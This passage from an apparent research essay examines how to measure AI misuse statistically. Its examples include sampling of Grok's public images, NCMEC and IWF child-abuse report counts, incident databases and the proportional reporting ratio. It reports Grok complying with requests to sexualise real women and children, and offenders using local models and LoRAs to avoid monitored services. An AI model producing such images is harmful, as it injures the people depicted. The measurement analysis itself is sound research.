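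Feinstein suggests establishing the absolute level by having outstanding examiners review a set of reference cases. A provider could ask an independent team, with plenty of time and access to outside intelligence, to review traffic its normal system had already processed. If the team found 20 misusers and the normal system had caught five of them, the system's detection probability would be about 25%, and each case it recorded would represent about four misusers. The team would also miss some misusers, so four would be a minimum, apart from sampling error and any mistaken accusations by the team.

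Such a comparison could also help explain the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% in Anthropic's risk figures. The company could run the detection tools from early 2025 and early 2026 on the same recent traffic, and measure how much more likely each set is to flag riskier accounts than other accounts. If that ratio were about 2.5 times as high for the newer tools, better detection could explain the whole rise. If it were the same for both sets, better detection could explain none of it.

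Inspectors could not do the same for models on people's own computers, because they would have no traffic to review. Better data from providers could therefore correct the estimate of hosted misuse in a comparison, but the estimate of local misuse would remain as uncertain as before.

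## Estimates from random samples of AI output

A random sample draws from all use, so it can include misuse that nobody noticed, which threat reports and ban totals leave out. Health researchers use random samples to find out how many people have had an infection. Clinics mostly test people who feel ill, so their counts miss mild cases. If researchers instead test randomly chosen residents' blood for antibodies, someone who never felt ill is as likely to be included as someone who went to hospital.

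For AI, the equivalent is to pick conversations or outputs at random and check each one for misuse. This is a probability sample if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The share of misuse in the sample estimates its prevalence, which is a misuse rate with conversations or outputs as the exposure. Detection still depends on whether the checkers recognise misuse, but no longer on whether a victim complained or an investigator had a lead.

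User reports can be a poor guide to how common forbidden content is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples content daily on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Across the site's policies, the prevalence of forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

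### Grok's public images

Outsiders can rarely sample a hosted model's output, because only the provider sees it. Grok, a chatbot from xAI, was an exception because it posts images publicly on the social network X, where users can reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. From late December 2025, users sent it a very large number of requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

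The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The campaign group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted. It judged 12,995 of the sampled images to be sexualised, and 101 of those to show children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represented about 231 posted images, which gives totals of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children.

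Those totals look more exact than they are. Another random draw of 20,000 images would have contained a slightly different number of children, and the usual formula shows by how much:

standard error = √[20,000 × 0.00505 × (1 − 0.00505)] ≈ 10

95% interval = 101 ± 1.96 × 10 ≈ 81 to 121

Multiplying by 231 gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives 2.97 to 3.03 million, a much narrower range in relative terms because these images are so common. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range for images of children, and the Center counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, a category that includes swimwear.

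Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

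This analysis covered 26 times as many images as the Center's, but it is not necessarily more reliable, because Conger and colleagues do not say how they chose the 525,000. If they chose at random, the sampling error would be about a tenth of a percentage point. If they favoured popular posts, for example, the estimate would be as biased as one from a smaller collection chosen the same way.

The Center also counted men and children, which explains most of the gap between 41% and 65%. A third collection supports this reading. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) gathered 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Of these, 53% showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and 81% of that group appeared to be women. So about 43% of all the images appeared to show women in such clothing, which is close to the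 Times figure, although the two periods overlap by only one day.

The collections differ much more on images of children. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, while the Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of the same size. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Bouchaud's images mostly came from before the surge, the definitions differ, and Bouchaud does not present the collection as representative. Any of these could account for a threefold difference in such a rare category.

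### What the image counts leave out

An AI tool did at least some of the Center's labelling, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, although a spokesperson for the Center told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). The difference hardly matters for the count of sexualised images, because a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the 7,005 other images would add only 70 to the 12,995. But a tool that wrongly judged one image in 1,000 to be a sexualised image of a child would add about 20 false cases, a fifth of the 101. The estimate for children therefore depends heavily on how carefully people checked those images.

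The Center did not examine the prompts either, so it could not tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented one, or from a picture that a woman had requested of herself. Some of the 65% is therefore not misuse, if misuse means deliberately harming someone else.

Public posts also disappear. Engadget reports that by 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X. If the Center had tried to collect the same 20,000 posts that day, it would have found about 29 of these images instead of 101.

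Private use is a bigger gap. X limited image generation on Grok's public account to paying users around 8 January and added further restrictions the following week. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private. Data from the public account would show the same fall whether users had stopped making such images or had moved to the app. AI Forensics also analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. It does not present them as a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such content is on the app.

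### From sexualised images to misuse

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came closer to measuring misuse because they examined what users had asked for. X refused their request for data, so they set up ten accounts that visited the page of Grok's latest replies at random times and collected about 20 conversations per visit, however busy Grok was. Conversations from quiet hours were therefore more likely to be selected, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is only approximately random.

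Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers collected 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could retrieve the images for 50,041 of these. An open-weight language model flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. A human annotator read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the rate to 2.94%. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so a rate calculated per user would be different.

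The difference between this 3% and the Center's 65% does not show that X's restrictions worked, because the Center counted images, used a broader definition and sampled an earlier period. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

The rate would be 2.96% if none of the 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, and 5.75% if all of them were. X or its users may have been more likely to delete abusive images, so the true rate could well be above 3.05%.

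The conversations that the model did not flag may matter as much. In a test on 200 conversations, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it had not, the model reportedly caught about 98% of true cases. A single missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would produce this figure. But those 100 were drawn from 47,398 unflagged conversations, so one miss in the test would correspond to about 470 overall. Adding them would raise the rate to about 4% and would mean that the model had caught only about three-quarters of true cases. This estimate is very uncertain, because one miss in 100 is compatible with anything from a dozen misses overall to more than 2,500.

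### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

If analysts know how often a detector errs, they can work back from the share of items it flags to the true prevalence. They need its sensitivity, the share of true misuse that it flags, and its specificity, the share of legitimate use that it leaves unflagged. The flags consist of misuse that the detector caught and legitimate use that it flagged by mistake:

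flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who devised it for medical screening tests.

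Such corrections can change a result considerably. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 British police incident logs, and the model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

False positives cause most trouble when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are misuse, a prevalence of 0.1%, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 legitimate ones, which is 999. Of its 1,899 flags, 53% are wrong, and the flagged share of 0.19% is almost double the true prevalence. The correction recovers the right answer:

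(0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.001

In practice, nobody knows the specificity exactly. If the analyst tested the detector on 10,000 legitimate conversations and found ten false flags, the best estimate of the false-positive rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With those two limits, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.16% and 0.007% respectively. Even a test on 10,000 conversations, which is far larger than most, would therefore leave the higher estimate more than twenty times the lower one. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues spend most of their checking effort on items that do not break the rules.

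The formula also gives a negative estimate when the detector flags a smaller share than its false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, set the estimate to zero in such cases. Its judge had correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flagged share below 3.2% became zero. That specificity was good enough for the study, but it would be useless for estimating misuse that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, as they do for a detector that barely beats guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

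Comparing misuse across deployment modes would require separate error rates for each mode. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the web contains text that AI has written or edited, using detectors whose false-positive rates varied with the language and type of site. The researchers estimated these rates partly from pages collected before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI and nearly every flag had to be false. Hosted and local models may also attract different languages and tasks, so applying one false-positive rate to both could create an apparent difference in misuse where none exists. Misuse researchers have no equivalent of the pre-2022 pages and must establish by hand which conversations are legitimate.

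### Sampling more heavily where misuse is likely

Measuring rare misuse also requires large samples. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, give or take nine. Analysts can get a more precise estimate by oversampling suspicious conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs and a classifier rates 10,000 of them as risky. Reviewers read one in ten of the risky outputs and one in 1,000 of the rest, or 1,990 in all. They find 80 cases of misuse in the first group and one in the second. Each case in the first group counts for ten and the case in the second counts for 1,000, so the estimated total is 800 + 1,000 = 1,800, a prevalence of 0.18%. Reviewers who read every output rated risky, and no others, could have found only about 800 of these. The example also shows the method's weakness,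 since more than half of the estimate depends on one output.

Pinterest's system works on this principle. It weights each item by how many people saw it and by its risk score from an existing safety model, with a small minimum weight so that every item can be selected. A language model then compares each sampled item with the written policy, and people check a random subset of its decisions. The system estimates the share of views, rather than items, that went to forbidden content. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk scores made violations six to 11 times as common in the samples.

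Their simulations suggest that moderate use of the risk scores works better than heavy use. Moderate use narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. A much stronger preference for risky items made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the researchers severely degraded the risk scores, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

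Better detection might explain the rise in risk among Anthropic's banned hacking accounts. In a weighted sample, better detection tools make the estimate more precise without shifting it, as long as the labelling stays the same. If Anthropic had drawn a weighted sample in each half of that year, it could have distinguished a change in its users from a change in its classifiers.

The language model that labels the sample can still drift, so Pinterest checks it against human judgments. Pinterest also treats sudden rises in measured prevalence as suspect, because when violations are rare, false positives raise the estimate more than missed cases lower it. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the labeller's error rates from items sampled with the same weighting, since a convenient set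 of test cases may be easier or harder to label than what users see. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so the paper is evidence that the method works at scale but not of how common violations are.

### When the detector flags nothing

No formula can correct the estimate from a detector that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human review found 23 distinct defects. When the flagged share is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative whatever the true defect rate, so the correction cannot recover any of the 23 defects.

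In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model that scored them wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125. But the pass/fail check did not use those notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. An outsider who saw only the pass rate could not have told this agent from one without faults.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when such a check finds no misuse, the result cannot set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is right when nobody has measured the detector's sensitivity. But if tests had shown that the detector catches 90% of misuse, and it then flagged none of 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate would probably be below about 0.02%.

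### Which deployment modes can be sampled

A provider that logs its hosted service has a complete list of conversations to sample from and can set each one's chance of selection. Grok's images were an easy case because the harm was usually visible in the picture or the request. Sampling does not make a scammer's innocent-looking translation request any easier to recognise. For fraud or hacking, sampling whole accounts would make more sense because reviewers could see how requests fit together.

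Companies that serve open-weight models could also estimate misuse from random samples. Many discard prompts and outputs immediately, but a host could label a random fraction of requests as it processes them and keep only the totals. Customers might reasonably object to any inspection, and hosts that expect embarrassing results have little reason to volunteer. The estimates would therefore apply only to the hosts that took part, not to all hosted open-weight use.

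Outsiders can sample public outputs, but companies can obstruct this work. After X's refusal, Fontana and colleagues used a method that probably broke the platform's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, into such images.

Visokay and colleagues drew a probability sample of 5.1 million web pages and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Some of that text must have come from models running on people's own computers, but nothing on a page reliably shows which. Such a sample could measure how much published material is abusive, but not how much of it came from each deployment mode. It would also miss everything that users never publish.

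Nobody holds a register of people who run models at home, let alone of their conversations, so researchers can't sample local use the way a blood survey can sample from a register of addresses. They could ask volunteers to install software that records a random part of their use, but someone making illegal images would be unlikely to agree. Weighting can't fill the gap, because it multiplies each sampled case by one divided by its chance of selection, and conversations with no chance of selection never enter the sample.

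Even if only a small share of AI use is unsampled, the overall misuse rate can be very uncertain. Suppose samples covered 90% of all AI use and found misuse in exactly 0.1% of it. With no information about the other 10%, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.09% and 10.09%. The true coverage is also unknown because, as Mengesha and colleagues found, usage data for most types of AI harm either do not exist or are not public.

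## Hotline reports and incident databases

Hotlines and incident databases don't need a list of users to sample from, so in principle they can record misuse from any deployment mode, including local use. If someone makes an abusive image at home and posts it online, anyone who sees it can report it. Epidemiologists call this passive surveillance, because the health authority waits for doctors to send in cases instead of testing people itself. Passive surveillance is cheap and can cover a whole country. But a case enters the count only if someone notices it, recognises it as AI misuse and reports it, either by choice or because the law requires it.

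The largest collection of such reports concerns child sexual exploitation. In the United States, companies and members of the public send them to the CyberTipline, the hotline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected abuse material they become aware of on their services. NCMEC offers companies a list of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse files, but using it is voluntary, and only 78 companies had access at the end of 2025. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent over 99% of that year's 21.3 million reports. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report, but only about 300 did, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total.

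### Amazon and the 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and apparently none of those concerned an AI-generated image, so the 22-fold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 is not a reliable measure of growth in AI-related abuse.

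Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received from companies in the first half of 2025, but said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The New York Times had published these figures in July 2025 in an article about a flood of AI-made abuse images online, and Bloomberg found out only in January 2026 what Amazon had been reporting. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had scanned the data it was collecting to train AI models and reported each file that matched a hash of a known abuse image of a real victim. Amazon had also set the matching threshold loosely to avoid missing anything, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files may not have shown abuse.

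This confusion was easy to make because the reporting form has one checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for newly generated images, text prompts requesting them, known abuse images that users upload with a prompt and, in Amazon's case, old photographs in training data. Companies can add an explanation in a text box. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash.

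The basic equation for recorded cases assumes that every case is genuine. Amazon's reports violate that assumption, because finding old abuse images in training data is not misuse of an AI system in any deployment mode. An analyst who assigned these reports to hosted models because an AI company filed them would have added 1.1 million false cases to the hosted count.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports. All the figures are minimums.

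| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
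| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

Without Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000, but subtracting 1.1 million from 1.5 million leaves 400,000. Rounding could explain much of the gap. The table may also understate the number of unclear reports, since EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200,000 for reports in which NCMEC could not determine AI's role.

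Excluding Amazon, reports rose between about fivefold and elevenfold, depending on the figures used. Dividing the remaining 400,000 reports by the 67,000 for 2024 gives a sixfold rise. But Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and a fair comparison should exclude it from both years. If all of those reports were among the 67,000, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to 400,000, or elevenfold. Using 330,000 instead of 400,000 lowers the two results to about fivefold and ninefold.

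Even this increase may be due in large part to a few companies. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI filed 75,000 of the 105,000 AI-related company reports that did not come from Amazon. If a company of that size starts checking more uploads, the national total can jump even if users behave the same way.

Comparisons with 2023 are even weaker. *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a calculation by Childlight, a child safety institute, that AI-related reports rose by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025. The calculation apparently leaves Amazon out, since it compares about 400,000 reports with 4,700. But NCMEC only gave companies a way to flag files as AI-generated in October 2023, so the starting figure comes from a year in which most reporters had no such option. According to EconoTimes, Childlight itself warned that reporting practices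 can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material.

NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. This matches the sum of the three categories with 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports, so the largest category, reports with no text prompt, makes up four-fifths of the total. Someone who uploads an abuse image to an AI service has probably committed a crime, but the report may not show whether they asked for a new image or received one.

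These upload reports exist because a service examined the file. When someone loads the same file into a program on their own computer, no company receives it, so none can report it. The two upload categories make up roughly half of the reports that remain after excluding Amazon's, and the probability of detecting the equivalent local use is close to zero.

### Counting files instead of reports

Another of NCMEC's counts comes closer to covering every deployment mode. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 of the images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. This count can include local use, because a social network might have reported a file that someone made at home and then posted.

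Over the same three years, companies flagged just over 11,000 files as AI-generated. If NCMEC's staff were right and all the files companies flagged were among the 158,000, companies identified about 7% of the AI-generated files they reported. They had no way to flag files for the first nine months, but this can hardly explain a fourteenfold difference. An analyst who relied on the companies' flags would therefore miss most of the AI-generated files NCMEC already had.

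NCMEC's staff must miss some synthetic images too. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material and gets it removed, says its experts can often tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. They don't have that clue when the child is unfamiliar or invented.

Neither count shows how the files were made. A social network that finds an AI-generated image on a user's page can identify the account that posted it, but usually not the model that produced it. The upload reports identify the service but leave out most local use. The file count includes files made locally, but they can rarely be identified as such.

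### Four trends from one hotline

The IWF's figures combine passive surveillance, through reports from the public, with active web searches by its analysts. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos for 2025 and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies 7,007 for 2024.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
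| Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |

AI-generated abuse material therefore more than doubled, rose slightly, rose very sharply or fell by a third, depending on the unit counted. The numbers of reports and files changed differently because the average report contained 36 files in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A single forum thread with hundreds of images can greatly change a yearly total of this size.

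The IWF cautions that the number of videos depends partly on "where our analysts are looking" and on what the public reports. It also notes that several open video models came out in 2025. Its analysts believe that offenders moved from still images to video, although the IWF does not record this. The fall in still images fits that account, but it would also fit analysts spending more time searching places where people share videos.

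Changes in searching cannot plausibly explain the whole rise in videos. If the true number had stayed the same, analysts would have had to be 265 times as likely to find each video in 2025 as in 2024. A very large real increase is much more likely, especially since the technology had just become available. But a modest change in where analysts looked could have produced the 15% rise in all files.

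The apparent growth also depends on the starting year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (slightly below the figure in the table). At that pace, the IWF would find 2.8 times as many still images in 2026 as in 2025, but only 1.8 times as many as in 2024.

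### What offenders say about open and hosted models

The IWF's analysts read the forums where offenders exchange advice, which gives them evidence about local use that NCMEC's reports lack. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). Offenders can run these models offline with any prompt and no moderation. They can also train small add-on files, known as LoRAs, to reproduce a particular child's likeness, using as few as 20 to 30 pictures and as little as 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. One dark web forum offered 202 such custom models when the analysts examined it in December 2025.

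On some forums, offenders advise each other against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear that a company could keep their data and trace them. A few forums ban members who try. Monitoring of hosted services therefore affects where misuse happens as well as how much of it is recorded. If monitoring drives cautious offenders to local models, the hosted share of known cases will overstate the hosted share of all cases by more than it would if offenders chose their tools without considering detection.

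This evidence has its own selection problem, because dark web forums attract people who care about anonymity. People who don't know or care that a service keeps logs would rarely appear there. The IWF limits its statement about cloud models to "these specific dark web offender communities". It has also found hosted chatbot sites that let users generate criminal images, and members of the public reached some of them through advertisements on mainstream social media. Based on the random sample of Grok's public images, Grok posted an estimated 23,000 sexualised pictures of children in 11 days, so people did use a hosted model despite the risk.

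NCMEC's reports and the IWF's forum research give nearly opposite impressions of the same crime because companies that run AI services report their own users, while analysts on offender forums mostly see people who avoid such services. Neither source shows what share of images came from each deployment mode. The IWF might be able to estimate part of this breakdown, because some images carry metadata naming the model and software that produced them. But users can remove the metadata, and those who take the most care to hide are the most likely to do so.

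The IWF says that it cannot see a substantial proportion of the material, which is on offline devices and encrypted networks. The main evidence for this is what forum members say and share, since nobody can count files that never leave a private computer.

### What incident databases can count

Public incident databases cover many more kinds of harm than the hotlines but contain far fewer cases. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AI Incident Database is smaller mainly because it relies on submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named contributors, while the OECD's automatic news search produces many duplicates.

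Duplicates can obscure a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's American entries for harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Both databases favour dramatic events with identifiable victims, reported in English. They probably favour hosted models too, because a journalist covering an incident with a well-known chatbot can name the product and ask the company for comment, while an article about a fraudster who runs a model at home may not mention AI at all.

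Better data about each incident could help, but reporting to public databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as a system's activity logs (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the paper that makes this point, recommends that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request. This would work for a company whose product has failed, but a criminal who runs a model locally is its deployer and has little reason to comply.

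The Agent Incident Registry is probably the most carefully constructed of these collections. It covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act on a person's behalf. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate events, and merged duplicates to reach 487 records, each supported by a quotation from a source. They excluded deepfakes and cases where someone merely tricked a chatbot into producing forbidden text. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

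Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but this does not mean that 38% of agent failures cause harm. In 285 of the records, security researchers had disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved real harm. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with real harm would fall even if agents caused as much harm as before.

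A single website can also affect the result. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out one security researcher's site raised this to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their counts "track who publishes" and cannot support estimates of how often agents fail. The registry is also hard to use for comparing deployment modes, because the fields the researchers describe include the vendor, the type of agent and the way an attack began, but not who operated the model.

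These databases can still establish that a kind of misuse has happened, and how. They can also provide a minimum number of cases once researchers remove the duplicates.

### Dividing incidents by usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to turn incident counts into something like a rate, similar to road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages the growth of four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published on enforcement and reports to NCMEC. Their usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini user counts, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on AI.

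Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350% a year. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by 80%. With any one series left out, the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%. Trout and colleagues see this as a sign, though not a definitive one, that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

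The ratio would also have fallen by 80% if AI had stayed as harmful per use but the share of incidents that observers recorded had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level by 2025. This is quite possible, because when people use chatbots 19 times as much, newspapers do not publish 19 times as many stories about chatbot failures, and a database with a small group of regular contributors cannot grow that fast either. Trout and colleagues also suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

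The evidence that the ratio fell is weaker for misuse, because many of the lawsuits and database entries concern other problems, such as copyright or inaccurate answers. When Trout and colleagues removed both, leaving only the companies' figures, the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable. Their only single-company comparison starts in 2024, which avoids that gap. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold in a year and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. The true fall could be larger, since OpenAI may have become better at finding violations.

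The usage index covers almost only hosted services, and the measure of business spending leaves out models that firms run themselves. This could make displacement look like an improvement in safety. If criminals moved from ChatGPT to models on their own computers while ordinary use of ChatGPT kept growing, recorded incidents would fall, and so would the ratio of incidents to use, even though the amount of crime had not changed.

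### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have long faced similar problems. Many doctors and patients never report suspected side effects, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble. Regulators therefore often compare the mix of reports about each drug rather than the number. If 5% of reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the first drug deserves a closer look, even if doctors report its side effects unusually often.

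This comparison is called the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). To apply it to deployment modes, let *a* be the number of recorded local cases that involve sexual images of children and *b* the number that involve fraud. Let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for hosted models. Then:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Suppose that local users commit 4,000 image offences and 6,000 frauds, while hosted users commit 2,000 image offences and 18,000 frauds. Images make up 40% of local misuse and 10% of hosted misuse, so the true ratio is four. Now suppose that observers record 1% of all local cases and 30% of all hosted cases:

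| Deployment mode | Recorded image cases | Recorded frauds | Share involving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Hosted | 600 | 5,400 | 10% |

The record contains 60 times as many hosted cases as local ones, although there were only twice as many hosted offences. Yet the PRR is 40% divided by 10%, which gives the correct answer of four. To see why, write N for the true number of image offences in one mode and F for the true number of frauds, with detection probabilities p and q:

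recorded share of images = pN / (pN + qF)

If p and q are equal, whether both are 1% or both are 30%, they cancel and leave N / (N + F), the true share. If they differ, the recorded share is wrong.

Observers probably record a larger share of image offences than of frauds when the model runs locally. Analysts can find images that offenders share on forums, but a scam message written with a local model looks like any other scam message. Suppose observers record 2% of local image offences and 0.2% of local frauds, while still recording 30% of both hosted offences. The local record then contains 80 image cases and 12 frauds. Images make up 87% of it, and the PRR rises to 8.7, more than twice the true value.

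A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, divides a/b by c/d and needs a weaker assumption. It allows image offences to be easier to detect than frauds, as long as they are easier by the same factor in both modes. In the example, the true odds ratio is six. If observers were five times as likely to record an image offence as a fraud in each mode, the reporting odds ratio would still be six, but the PRR would fall to about 2.2. Even the weaker assumption is doubtful here, because hosted services can check uploaded images against known hashes and read fraudsters' prompts, and nobody can do either for local use.

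A large number of reports from one source can also distort both measures. Suppose a company like Amazon adds 12,000 automatic reports about training data to the hosted image cases in the table. Images' share of the hosted record rises from 10% to 70%, and the PRR falls from 4 to 0.57. An analyst would conclude that image abuse was more typical of hosted models, when the opposite was true.

The PRR also doesn't measure how common misuse is. A ratio of four means that images make up four times as large a share of local misuse as of hosted misuse. Local users could still commit fewer image offences per person than hosted users, and checking this would require the number of users in each group.

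### Who has to report

Laws that require reporting can raise the probability that misuse is detected, but existing ones do so unevenly. Mengesha and colleagues describe the AI-specific duties as narrow and fragmented. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable models) must report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a law requiring AI-specific incident reports.

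The table sets these laws beside the American duty to report child sexual exploitation, which applies whether or not AI was involved.

| Law | Developer of an open-weight model | Company hosting another developer's open weights | Person running a model locally |
|---|---|---|---|
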